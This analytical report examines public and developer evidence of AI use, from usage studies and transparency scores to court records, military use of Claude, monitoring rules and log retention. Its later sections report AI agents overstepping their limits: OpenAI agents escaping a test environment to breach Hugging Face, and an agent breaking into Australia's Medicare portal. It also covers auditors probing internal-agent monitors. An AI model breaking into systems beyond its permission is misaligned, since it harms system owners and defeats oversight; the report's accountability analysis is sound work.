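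The code contained the forms officers had to fill in and the categories they could choose from. The app prompted them to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car, and to investigate people who used too much electricity or had one of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many services for getting around censorship. Programmers have to specify every field in the code, whereas a manual might have described these features vaguely or left them out.

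Even an app's code can give a false picture of what the app does. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face-recognition technology from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. It later issued a correction because the Face++ code in the app did not work. Programmers often leave unused code in software, so an examiner has to establish that a function can run as well as that it exists.

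The app also couldn't show how often police used each form, or how the central system decided whom to flag. Human Rights Watch relied on interviews with former residents and on official documents to learn more about actual practice. A copy of ELITE would probably have the same limitation. DHS's inventory lists it under Palantir's cloud service, so the scores presumably come from a remote server. An examiner with an agent's phone might recover the screens but not how the scores are calculated.

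## What developers disclose, set against the records

Whoever runs an AI system's servers, usually the developer for the most widely used models, can count every query, which nobody can do from a copy of the app or its manual. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies based on samples of their users' conversations. These studies show what share of all use a particular kind of use makes up, which court files, tenders and leaks almost never do. But the developer chooses what to count, leaves out some of its customers and seldom lets anyone check the result.

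### How the large usage studies work

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, according to Grounding Page's summary, *How People Are Using ChatGPT*. A language model filtered the messages for privacy, then five automated classifiers sorted them into categories.

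Writing was one of the largest uses of ChatGPT, although its share of messages fell from 36 to 24 percent. It made up about 40 percent of work messages, according to a summary by United Nations University, and in two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Users asked for advice or information in about 49 percent of all messages.

In a sample of 1.1 million messages, the sampling error on a share of 24 percent is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The classifiers' mistakes matter much more. As in the World Bank's count of AI contracts, even a low rate of false matches can inflate a rare category, and a bigger sample would not fix this.

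Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Economic Index, on its Claude models. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs accounted for 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product. Since November 2025, personal use had risen from 35 to 42 percent of conversations, while coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent.

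For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of from a single week. It also added a classifier for what people take away from a conversation, most commonly explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

The daily samples allow a rough check on the classifiers. On 14 and 15 April, just before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were about eight times as common as on an average day in May, then dropped sharply. Requests for recipes peak around 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m. A classifier that labelled conversations largely at random would not reproduce these patterns. But the patterns don't show that the measured levels are right, because a classifier that missed half of all tax questions would still show the same spike.

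Only developers can show everyday use of this kind. People rarely sue over a recipe, and agencies rarely buy systems to give sleep advice, so someone who knew AI only from court files and leaks would think of it mainly as a tool for police, lawyers and officials in trouble.

### What the labels mean

The Economic Index sorts conversations by task and matches each task to the occupation that typically performs it, without observing the user's job. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Although the survey sample isn't representative, the 4 percent figure is probably a poor estimate of the share of managers among Claude's users.

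These studies support the claim that people used a model on an enormous scale, but they contain little evidence about whether anyone relied on the answers. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products. Many people apparently left nearly all the writing to Claude, but Anthropic could not see whether they published the result or read it first. The March edition reports how often conversations succeeded, as rated by Claude itself.

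How often AI is used for a task is also a poor guide to the task's importance. In November 2026 Anthropic released a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

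### Shares without totals

Outside records usually give counts without a denominator, while developers' studies often give shares without the total number of conversations. For example, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations over three months, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of more casual users. If the total number of conversations grew by more than about 58 percent in that time, the number involving coursework rose even though its share fell.

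People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by the time of the study, so the 24 percent about writing came to roughly 600 million a day. A use that makes up one message in 100,000 would still occur about 25,000 times a day.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Lawsuits have made a few such conversations public in detail, but they can't show how common these conversations are. OpenAI warned that they are rare and hard to detect, so the estimate may include many false alarms. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made things worse, which is the main question in the lawsuits.

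### Who is missing from the studies

The ChatGPT study covers only consumer accounts, not the versions OpenAI sells to businesses, schools and governments or the software other companies build on its models. It also excludes people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted chats, and accounts OpenAI had banned. Most of these exclusions have sensible privacy reasons. But excluding banned accounts removes many of the people who misused ChatGPT most, so the study is a poor basis for estimating misuse.

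The Economic Index covers Claude's consumer products and the traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic through its API, the interface that lets software use a model. Anthropic (2026) describes this API traffic as mostly business use. The index does not cover organisations that reach Claude through another company's cloud service, or any use on classified networks.

Government use therefore mostly falls outside both studies. An official who types a work question into a personal account may be in the sample, but no published category separates officials from other users, so a city clerk's letter to a congressman would appear only as writing.

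Outsiders can't repeat the studies either, because the conversations stay with the company. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This deals with the complaint that developers answer only their own questions, which Anthropic, to its credit, raised itself. But the groups still depended on Anthropic's tool and data, so an error or omission in either would have carried over into their results.

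### Misuse reports, data requests and system cards

Developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. No tender or court file would have revealed this. The report is strong evidence that the group used Claude, because Anthropic had records of the sessions. Outsiders have to take the attribution to China largely on trust.

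These reports are case studies chosen by the developer. They can include only misuse that the developer noticed, and a company has some reason to publish cases in which it detected and stopped an attack. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what 13 developers disclose and concludes that developers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

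Even the counts for abuse material are hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Misuse probably did not grow eightyfold in a year. ChatGPT had many more users, more of its features accepted images, and OpenAI had put more effort into detection, all of which would raise the count even if the average user had behaved no worse.

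OpenAI and some other developers also publish counts of government requests for user data. These counts measure how often the police and other authorities want to know what a user typed, and so how often chats might end up as evidence. They aren't evidence of how governments use AI, because they don't include an agency's own use of tools such as ChatGPT.

A system card is the document a developer publishes when it releases a model. It reports the results of safety tests and the protections the developer has added. Developers write most of it before the public has used the model. Much like a manual, it is good evidence of what a model can do and which dangers the developer looked for, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still comply when a user phrases it differently.

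### Scoring what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Five questions concern usage data, such as the amount of use and its spread across countries. Seven concern impact, including the five largest government contracts for the model. Another seven concern monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses incidents of misuse.

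| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

An average of 25 percent on usage data means the typical company answered little more than one of the five questions. OpenAI prepared its submission in May and June 2025, before its ChatGPT study came out, so it would probably score higher now.

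Writer's perfect score looks odd, because Wan and colleagues also found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The likely explanation is that, under the scoring rules, a company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does. Writer and IBM sell to other businesses, and both disclosed that their customers don't tell them how much they use the models or for what. The rule is fair because it rewards candour, but it means that a developer with a high score on usage data may know very little about how people use its model.

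The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed, but much of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several of the rest stricter. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Most of those that declined or did not reply were never scored, so the averages may overstate the industry's transparency.

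Partnership on AI is more positive about the period since. It credits the leading developers with significant progress on sharing usage information in 2025 and 2026, and rates the others' progress "limited" in one summary and "moderate" in another. The review covered four practices, divided into 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). It measures whether developers have adopted these practices, and a company can make great progress from almost nothing, so the findings are compatible with Wan and colleagues' low scores.

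### Suppliers' forms for public buyers

Government buyers can question suppliers directly. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, has a form for this, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers graded 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

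The suppliers were good at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top grade on that topic. They were much worse at explaining how the products worked. Twenty-two forms got the lowest grade on training data, which one supplier described only as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Some of the figures suppliers did give were closer to sales claims, such as a cut of 70 to 90 percent in the time it takes to write a report.

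The Coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Suppliers also worry that competitors will read the forms, and one told the researchers that "everything's FOIAed". Some suppliers don't know the answers because they built their product on another company's model and can't see what went into it.

The forms therefore serve more as advertising than as information, at least on the topics that matter most for safety. The researchers recommend treating them as the start of a conversation with the supplier, which seems sensible, since the buyer can press the supplier on a vague answer. Treating them as a test would be a mistake. Hundreds of vendors have used the form in some way, and the 39 forms may be better than average because their suppliers chose to submit them.

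The forms are weaker evidence of use than a tender. A supplier can fill one in before any government has asked for the product, so a completed form supports none of the five levels. It can still help an outsider decide what to request, as an inventory entry can.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

A court can make a developer hand over users' actual conversations. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, first asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced or replaced their journalism. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from the consumer chats it had kept from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed.

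OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that seemed to involve the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the chats were irrelevant and that producing them would expose the private thoughts of people outside the case. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that even chats without any of the publishers' text could matter, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on what people generally use ChatGPT for. He also reasoned that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

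OpenAI's privacy argument has merit. People put their names, illnesses and employers into their messages, and software that removes identifying details will miss some of them. A distinctive story can also identify someone without a name. But these risks are mainly a reason not to publish the chats, which nobody had proposed. A protective order restricts them to the publishers' lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential. The publishers also had a good reason to want the whole sample, because a search designed by OpenAI would have let one side decide what was relevant.

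For research on AI use, the sample would be extraordinarily valuable. If a use makes up a known share of chats, the expected number in the sample and its approximate sampling error are:

expected number = sample size × share of chats

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(expected number)

A use that makes up one chat in 100,000 should therefore appear about 200 times in a sample of 20 million, with a sampling error of about 7 percent. The next table compares this with a sample of 1.1 million, the size used in the ChatGPT study.

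| Share of chats | Expected in 20 million | Sampling error | Expected in 1.1 million | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | 1,100 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 7% | 11 | 30% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 22% | 1 | About 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 71% | 0 or 1 | Not measurable |

If a use never appeared in a random sample of 20 million chats, it would be fairly safe to conclude that it accounted for fewer than about one in 7 million chats overall.

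Somebody would still have to find the 200 chats. A classifier that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would return about 2,200, only 9 percent of them correct. That is a problem for a fully automated study, but a few people could read all 2,200 within weeks and throw out the mistakes. The 200 chats might also come from far fewer than 200 people, which would make the true error larger than 7 percent. With identifying details removed, it could be hard to tell how many people wrote them.

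Even a perfect count would miss some uses, because the sample excludes business accounts and software built on OpenAI's models. It also excludes chats that users had deleted and OpenAI had not kept, and people with something to hide are probably more likely to delete their chats. The sample ends in November 2024, so it can't include the prompts in the humanities-grants case, which date from the following spring.

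### Claude in the US military

The US military's use of Claude is a good case for comparing developer disclosures with outside records, because Anthropic and the government went to court and each had reason to contradict the other.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and other national-security agencies were using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. This is unusually direct for a developer, but the list has no numbers or dates, and "operational planning" could mean anything from scheduling trucks to choosing targets.

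Amodei wrote it during a dispute with the department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The list helped him argue that Anthropic was already a committed supplier to the military, so he had a reason to make the use sound important. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

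Trump's order is good evidence that the department was using Claude. It gave the department six months to phase the software out, which would have made little sense if nobody was using it. The government had no wish to flatter Anthropic at that point, so its order is stronger evidence of use than another statement from the company.

In a court filing in April 2026, Anthropic stated that it cannot observe Claude once the model runs on classified networks. One of its executives had already declared, under penalty of perjury, that the company could not see what military users typed or turn the model off remotely. The claim is plausible, since classified networks are designed to keep outsiders out. It also helped Anthropic's case, because the company could hardly sabotage a model it couldn't reach.

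But the admission is also awkward for Anthropic, which is a reason to accept it. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it can't check whether the military respects the two restrictions it went to court over. It would have to rely on the contract, the model's refusals and what its customers choose to tell it.

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company thought somebody was crossing its red lines. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's account, because most of it concerns whether the company can control Claude, not whether it can see how Claude is used. Anthropic says it can't interfere remotely, but a developer that can't see a model in use could still train a new version to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. The military could, however, test a new version before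 installing it. Neither side's argument includes public evidence of what Claude did in any particular operation.

The most serious question is whether anyone relied on Claude in choosing targets. The Wall Street Journal reported that US commanders used Claude in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, partly to help identify targets. The report relies on unnamed sources, and no public log or document confirms the details. The Next Web reported that in June Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit an Iranian school.

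His answer fits the April filing. It also shows how little the February list could establish, because a developer can know in general that the military uses its model for planning and intelligence without knowing whether it contributed to a strike that killed children. Amodei might have learned more by asking the department or Palantir, whose software reportedly gave commanders access to Claude, but either could have refused to answer or answered only on condition that he kept it secret. His remark is therefore not evidence that Claude was uninvolved.

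The public evidence supports three of the five levels well. Both sides agree that the department bought access to Claude, made it available on classified networks and used it. Journalists have reported that commanders relied on it, but the records that could confirm this are probably classified, so neither a freedom-of-information request nor the official AI inventory is likely to reveal them. Developers usually have better evidence than the public about how their models are used, but in this case the developer has nearly the same evidence as everyone else.

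### Five deployments compared

Developers' statements seldom contradict the records outright, mostly because a developer typically describes the product or its users as a whole, while a record describes what a few people did on a particular day. The clearest conflicts arise when a supplier makes a specific claim about how its product works in practice, as Axon did about Draft One, its software for writing police reports. The table also includes Palantir's ELITE map for immigration officers and the Chinese military's requests for DeepSeek.

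| Deployment | What the developer said | What the records showed | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the US military | Anthropic listed broad uses and said it can't see use on classified networks | A contract and an order to phase Claude out over six months; press reports of use in Iran, but no public logs | No. Both support "used", and neither settles "relied on" |
| ChatGPT in the humanities-grants case | OpenAI published shares of consumer use, with no separate figure for officials | The prompt, the answers and testimony about how two officials used them | No. They cover different ground |
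| DeepSeek in the Chinese military | DeepSeek scored zero for disclosure on usage, impact and monitoring | Requests, and some contracts, for systems built on its models | There is almost nothing to compare |
| ELITE at ICE | Palantir said it only processes data and that the tool is not for prioritising places in bulk | An officer testified that his team chose areas where many possible targets seemed to live | Partly. The stated purpose and one team's practice differ |
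| Draft One in police departments | Axon promoted its audit log as the main transparency measure | Sample logs revealed little about how officers used the tool, and the software did not keep the first draft | Yes, on how much the log reveals |

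## Using public records to monitor frontier models

Court files, contracts and released chats sometimes show frontier models being used in settings that developers' statistics leave out. Whether these records can help monitor a model after its release depends on what information the monitoring needs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides that information into three categories. Integration and usage information covers which products and industries use a model, and how much. Application usage information covers what people do with the model in a particular product, such as one that screens job applicants. Impact and incident information covers the effects on people, including accidents and near misses.

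| Category | Who usually has it | What public records can supply | What they mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | The company hosting the model | Government buyers, prices, dates and sometimes the model | Total volume, private firms, free accounts |
| Application usage | The company running the application | Some chats, from lawsuits and FOI releases | Nearly all other chats |
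| Impact and incidents | Often nobody, until an outsider looks | Testimony, rulings, complaints, correspondence | Harm that nobody noticed or could sue over |

Public records are most useful for the third category and least useful for measuring volumes. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request, including total use, use by sector and region, and the numbers of declined requests and closed accounts. A lawsuit might happen to expose one of these figures, but generally only the companies can count them.

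Stein and colleagues argue that the categories are most useful when somebody connects them, but outside records are usually not enough to do this. For example, testimony describes how an app matched the face of the woman in Oregon to two wrong names, but no public record gives the number of scans.

Companies have less of an advantage when their models are open-weight. Stein and colleagues point out that anyone can in theory run such a model on private hardware, which would make it hard to collect usage data at scale. When a buyer does this, the developer has no log to disclose. A tender that names DeepSeek is weak evidence of use, but it may be better than any evidence DeepSeek could provide about that buyer.

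### What developers have to report after release

Four sets of rules and promises matter most in late 2026. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares three of them as they stood in January 2026. The fourth is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties that concern a model in use |
|---|---|---|
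| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary, but signatories use it to comply with the EU's AI Act | Describe how the model is used; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; start date set for 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours; summarise internal use every quarter |
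| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Monitor models during deployment; have an outside auditor assess the monitoring |

The EU code comes closest to requiring information about use itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer's report on each of its most capable models must cover past and expected uses, including any work on building or evaluating other models. The developer sends this report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

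The American laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give an example of what this leaves out. When OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. An official's reliance on an invented statute would be even further from the definition.

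SB 53 also exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries from California's public-records law. The state is to publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027. There is a case for the exemption, because a detailed report could help an attacker, but it prevents people from getting these records through FOI requests. Such requests produced some of the best evidence on how officials use chatbots. Kwon and Casper also found no independent way to verify what developers report under either state law.

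The accord may help with verification because its third layer requires an independent outsider to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before any auditing has begun.

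As described, none of the four requires a developer to publish how a particular customer uses its model, so a researcher who wants to know how a police force uses a chatbot still has to ask the force.

### The Medicare portal and the problem of delay

Monitoring is only useful if the information arrives in time to act on it. The ChatGPT screening of humanities grants took place in March 2025. The exhibits became public in March 2026, and the ruling came that May, when the grants had been gone for over a year.

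Incidents that developers report themselves can become public sooner, though there may still be a delay. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually applies to public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

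| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement is reported | 97 |
| 23 November | A minister releases the correspondence | 157 |

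The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. According to the article's headline, the breach may also have affected three other government systems.

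Of the 97 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and another 14 before the public heard. Reporting deadlines mainly affect the 29 days. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under a 72-hour limit, the report would have been due by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because such limits start only once the developer knows about the incident. Reporting to a state office in California would not necessarily have alerted the Australian agency either.

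Tenders and lawsuits would not have revealed the breach early. Services Australia had not bought the agent, so there was no contract to find, and nobody can sue over a breach they don't know about. The most likely outside source of evidence was the portal's server, since an intruder who runs commands on a server usually leaves traces there. But the released correspondence shows that the agency's investigation started with OpenAI's email, which staff first noticed about a day and a half after it arrived.

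The minister later released the correspondence after a senator asked for it. It showed that OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before telling the agency, and that the email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. Neither side had much reason to publicize these facts. In this case, public records were useful for checking how the developer and the government had handled the incident, though not for discovering it.

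A wider comparison shows that lawsuits are not always the slowest route.

| Use or incident | When it happened | When evidence came out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the humanities-grants case | March 2025 | Exhibits in March 2026; ruling in May 2026 | 12 months; 14 months |
| ChatGPT's draft of Kingsland's data-centre rules | December 2025 | Released chats, reported in autumn 2026 | 9 months or more |
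| ICE's use of the ELITE app in Oregon | Raid on 30 October 2025 | Testimony on 2 December 2025; press reports in January 2026 | 5 weeks; 11 weeks |
| Hackers' use of Claude Code | Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's report in November 2025 | 2 months after detection |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | Announcement on 24 September 2026 | 14 weeks |

The Oregon testimony came quickly because the plaintiffs were asking for an urgent order and the judge had to hear evidence before deciding. A damages claim would probably have taken much longer.

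These cases make delays look shorter than they are, because the table can include only events that have become public. It leaves out, for example, any misuse from 2024 that is still secret, which has already gone undisclosed for longer than any delay listed. A fair estimate would have to follow a fixed group of events, such as every incident an auditor finds in a developer's files for 2025, and record how many had become public by a given date.

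Dates in public catalogues need care too. The AI Incident Database dates the Medicare breach 18 June, a day earlier than the Australian documents, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. More importantly, this is the date of the incident, so a chart of entries by date would show a breach in June that the public didn't know about until late September.

### Estimating what two lists miss

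Outsiders can sometimes apply a method from ecology to estimate how many uses of AI they have missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch another batch and count the marked ones. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

Two lists of AI uses can replace the two catches. In an invented example, court files reveal 40 uses of AI by government agencies, contracts reveal 100, and 10 appear on both lists. Researchers therefore know of 130 different uses. Courts have revealed 10 of the 100 uses on the contract list, or 10 percent. If courts reveal 10 percent of all uses, the 40 on the court list imply a total of 400:

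estimated total = (uses on list A × uses on list B) ÷ uses on both lists = (40 × 100) ÷ 10 = 400

This formula tends to give totals that are too high when the overlap is small. A standard correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

corrected total = (41 × 101) ÷ 11 − 1 ≈ 375

The two lists would then have missed about 245 uses. With only ten matches, the margin of error from chance alone is wide, and the total number of uses could be anywhere from roughly 200 to 550. Even so, an estimate like this is more informative than the count of 130.

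The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a use's chance of being on the other, which is rarely true of public records. Reporters often look for a contract because of a lawsuit, and a published contract can give a lawyer the idea for a lawsuit. Both produce extra matches, which make the lists look more complete than they are. If the true total were 800, independent lists of 40 and 100 uses would share about 5. If reporters following up lawsuits raised the overlap to 10, the formula would give 400, half the true number.

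The bias can also go the other way. Many uses that reach court involve a free or personal account, which leaves no contract. Suppose that the true total is 400, so that independent lists would share 10 uses, but for this reason they share only 4. The formula then gives 1,000. In general:

estimated total = true total ÷ (actual overlap ÷ overlap expected from independent lists)

An analyst usually doesn't know the ratio in brackets, but can try plausible values. The analyst should double the estimate if the lists overlap twice as much as independent lists would, and halve it if they overlap half as much. In the first example, the total could then be anywhere from 200 to 800 before allowing for chance.

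Both lists also have to count the same level of use. If staff never switched on the systems in 40 of the 100 contracts, only 60 entries are actual uses and the estimate falls from 400 to 240. Researchers may also miss matches, because a lawsuit may name a product while the contract names only the reseller. If they missed three of the ten matches, their estimate would be about 570 instead of 400.

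A third list, such as uses found through FOI requests, would let statisticians estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists instead of guessing it. But adding lists will not count uses that could not have appeared on any of them, such as those on classified networks. The method is probably best for a narrow question, like how many police forces in one state used a particular product last year, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all uses of AI.

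### Watching dockets and tenders

The cheapest way to improve these lists would be to have somebody search new court filings, tenders and award notices every week for the names of models and developers, save a copy of anything relevant, and record which level of use it supports. Saving copies matters because records can disappear, as the Chinese military tenders did. Stein and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could start by having the offices that catalogue AI risks monitor public channels for evidence of harm.

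One-off studies use different search terms and definitions, which makes their counts harder to compare. If researchers instead searched every week using the same rules, an increase would be easier to interpret. They would have to add new model names, but could keep reporting the count from the old terms alongside the new one.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. The US federal courts charge ten cents a page for most filings, up to $3 a document, so 5,000 documents would cost at most $15,000. Having people check the documents would cost more, because software would flag many irrelevant ones. The main weakness is coverage. The watch would have detected the grants case only once ACLS filed evidence about ChatGPT, and it would not have detected the Medicare breach before the announcement.

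A reporting system for people who run into problems could fill part of that gap. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse event reporting, which regulators use for medicines, because even well-designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. They argue that existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers. Such a system would still depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved.

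### Usage reports and log retention

Public agencies could get better records by requiring them in contracts. The proposed Clearview purchase, for example, called for a monthly spreadsheet of logins and searches. A chatbot contract could require similar reports on the number of active users, the number of queries, the model version and the broad type of task. The agency could then divide the number of complaints by the number of queries to get a rough complaint rate.

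The most valuable figure would be how often staff rejected or changed the output, because it helps indicate how much they relied on it. Many products could record this automatically when an officer edits a draft or overrides a score. The figure would be imperfect, since staff may accept a suggestion that matches what they had already decided, but it would be much better evidence than a promise that humans make the final decision.

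A usage clause can also provide counts where the developer can't see how its model is used, as Anthropic says is the case for Claude on classified networks. The buyer could keep the figures and show them to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, though the public would still not see them.

These methods work only if the underlying logs still exist. Axon's report-writing software didn't keep its first drafts, for example, so FOI requests could not obtain them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back over records of billions of test and training runs. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, the evidence would probably have been gone before anyone looked.

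The EU's AI Act requires logs of systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months. That would have been too short in the grants case, where the depositions took place about nine months after the events. A two-year minimum for official uses would cover every delay in the comparison above. It should apply to prompts, answers and model versions, and a lawsuit or FOI request should pause deletion. A longer minimum would preserve more evidence, but each extra year adds less of it and exposes more private material to theft.

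### Giving auditors something to check against

Outside auditors could make far better use of public records than outside researchers can, because auditors with access to a company's internal records can check whether its monitoring detected a misuse that later came to light in court. The company didn't choose these cases, so they test its monitoring more fairly than examples it supplies itself.

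Suppose an auditor finds 50 confirmed misuses of a model in court files and other public records, and the developer's monitoring had flagged 10 of them. The monitoring then seems to catch about 20 percent of misuses. If it correctly flagged 3,000 that year, there were probably about 15,000 in total, although the sample is small and the true figure could be from about 9,000 to 27,000. This is the two-list estimate again, with the developer's files as one of the lists.

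The 50 cases probably include too many failures, because when monitoring works, the developer may block the user before anybody is hurt, and the case never reaches court. This would make the monitoring look worse than it is. An auditor should therefore treat the 20 percent as a reason to examine the 40 missed cases, not as a measure of how well the monitoring works. It would be especially useful to learn whether the cases were missed because of a weak classifier, a missing log or a type of harm the monitoring was not set up to detect.

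Auditors could also use released records to test whether a developer's logs are complete. If a city has published a chat with its date and account, an auditor can check whether the log contains it. A few chats might be missing for innocent reasons, such as a user deleting them, but a pattern of missing chats would suggest that the developer's statistics are incomplete.

This requires more access than some investigators have had. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues describe a more encouraging case. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking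 some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

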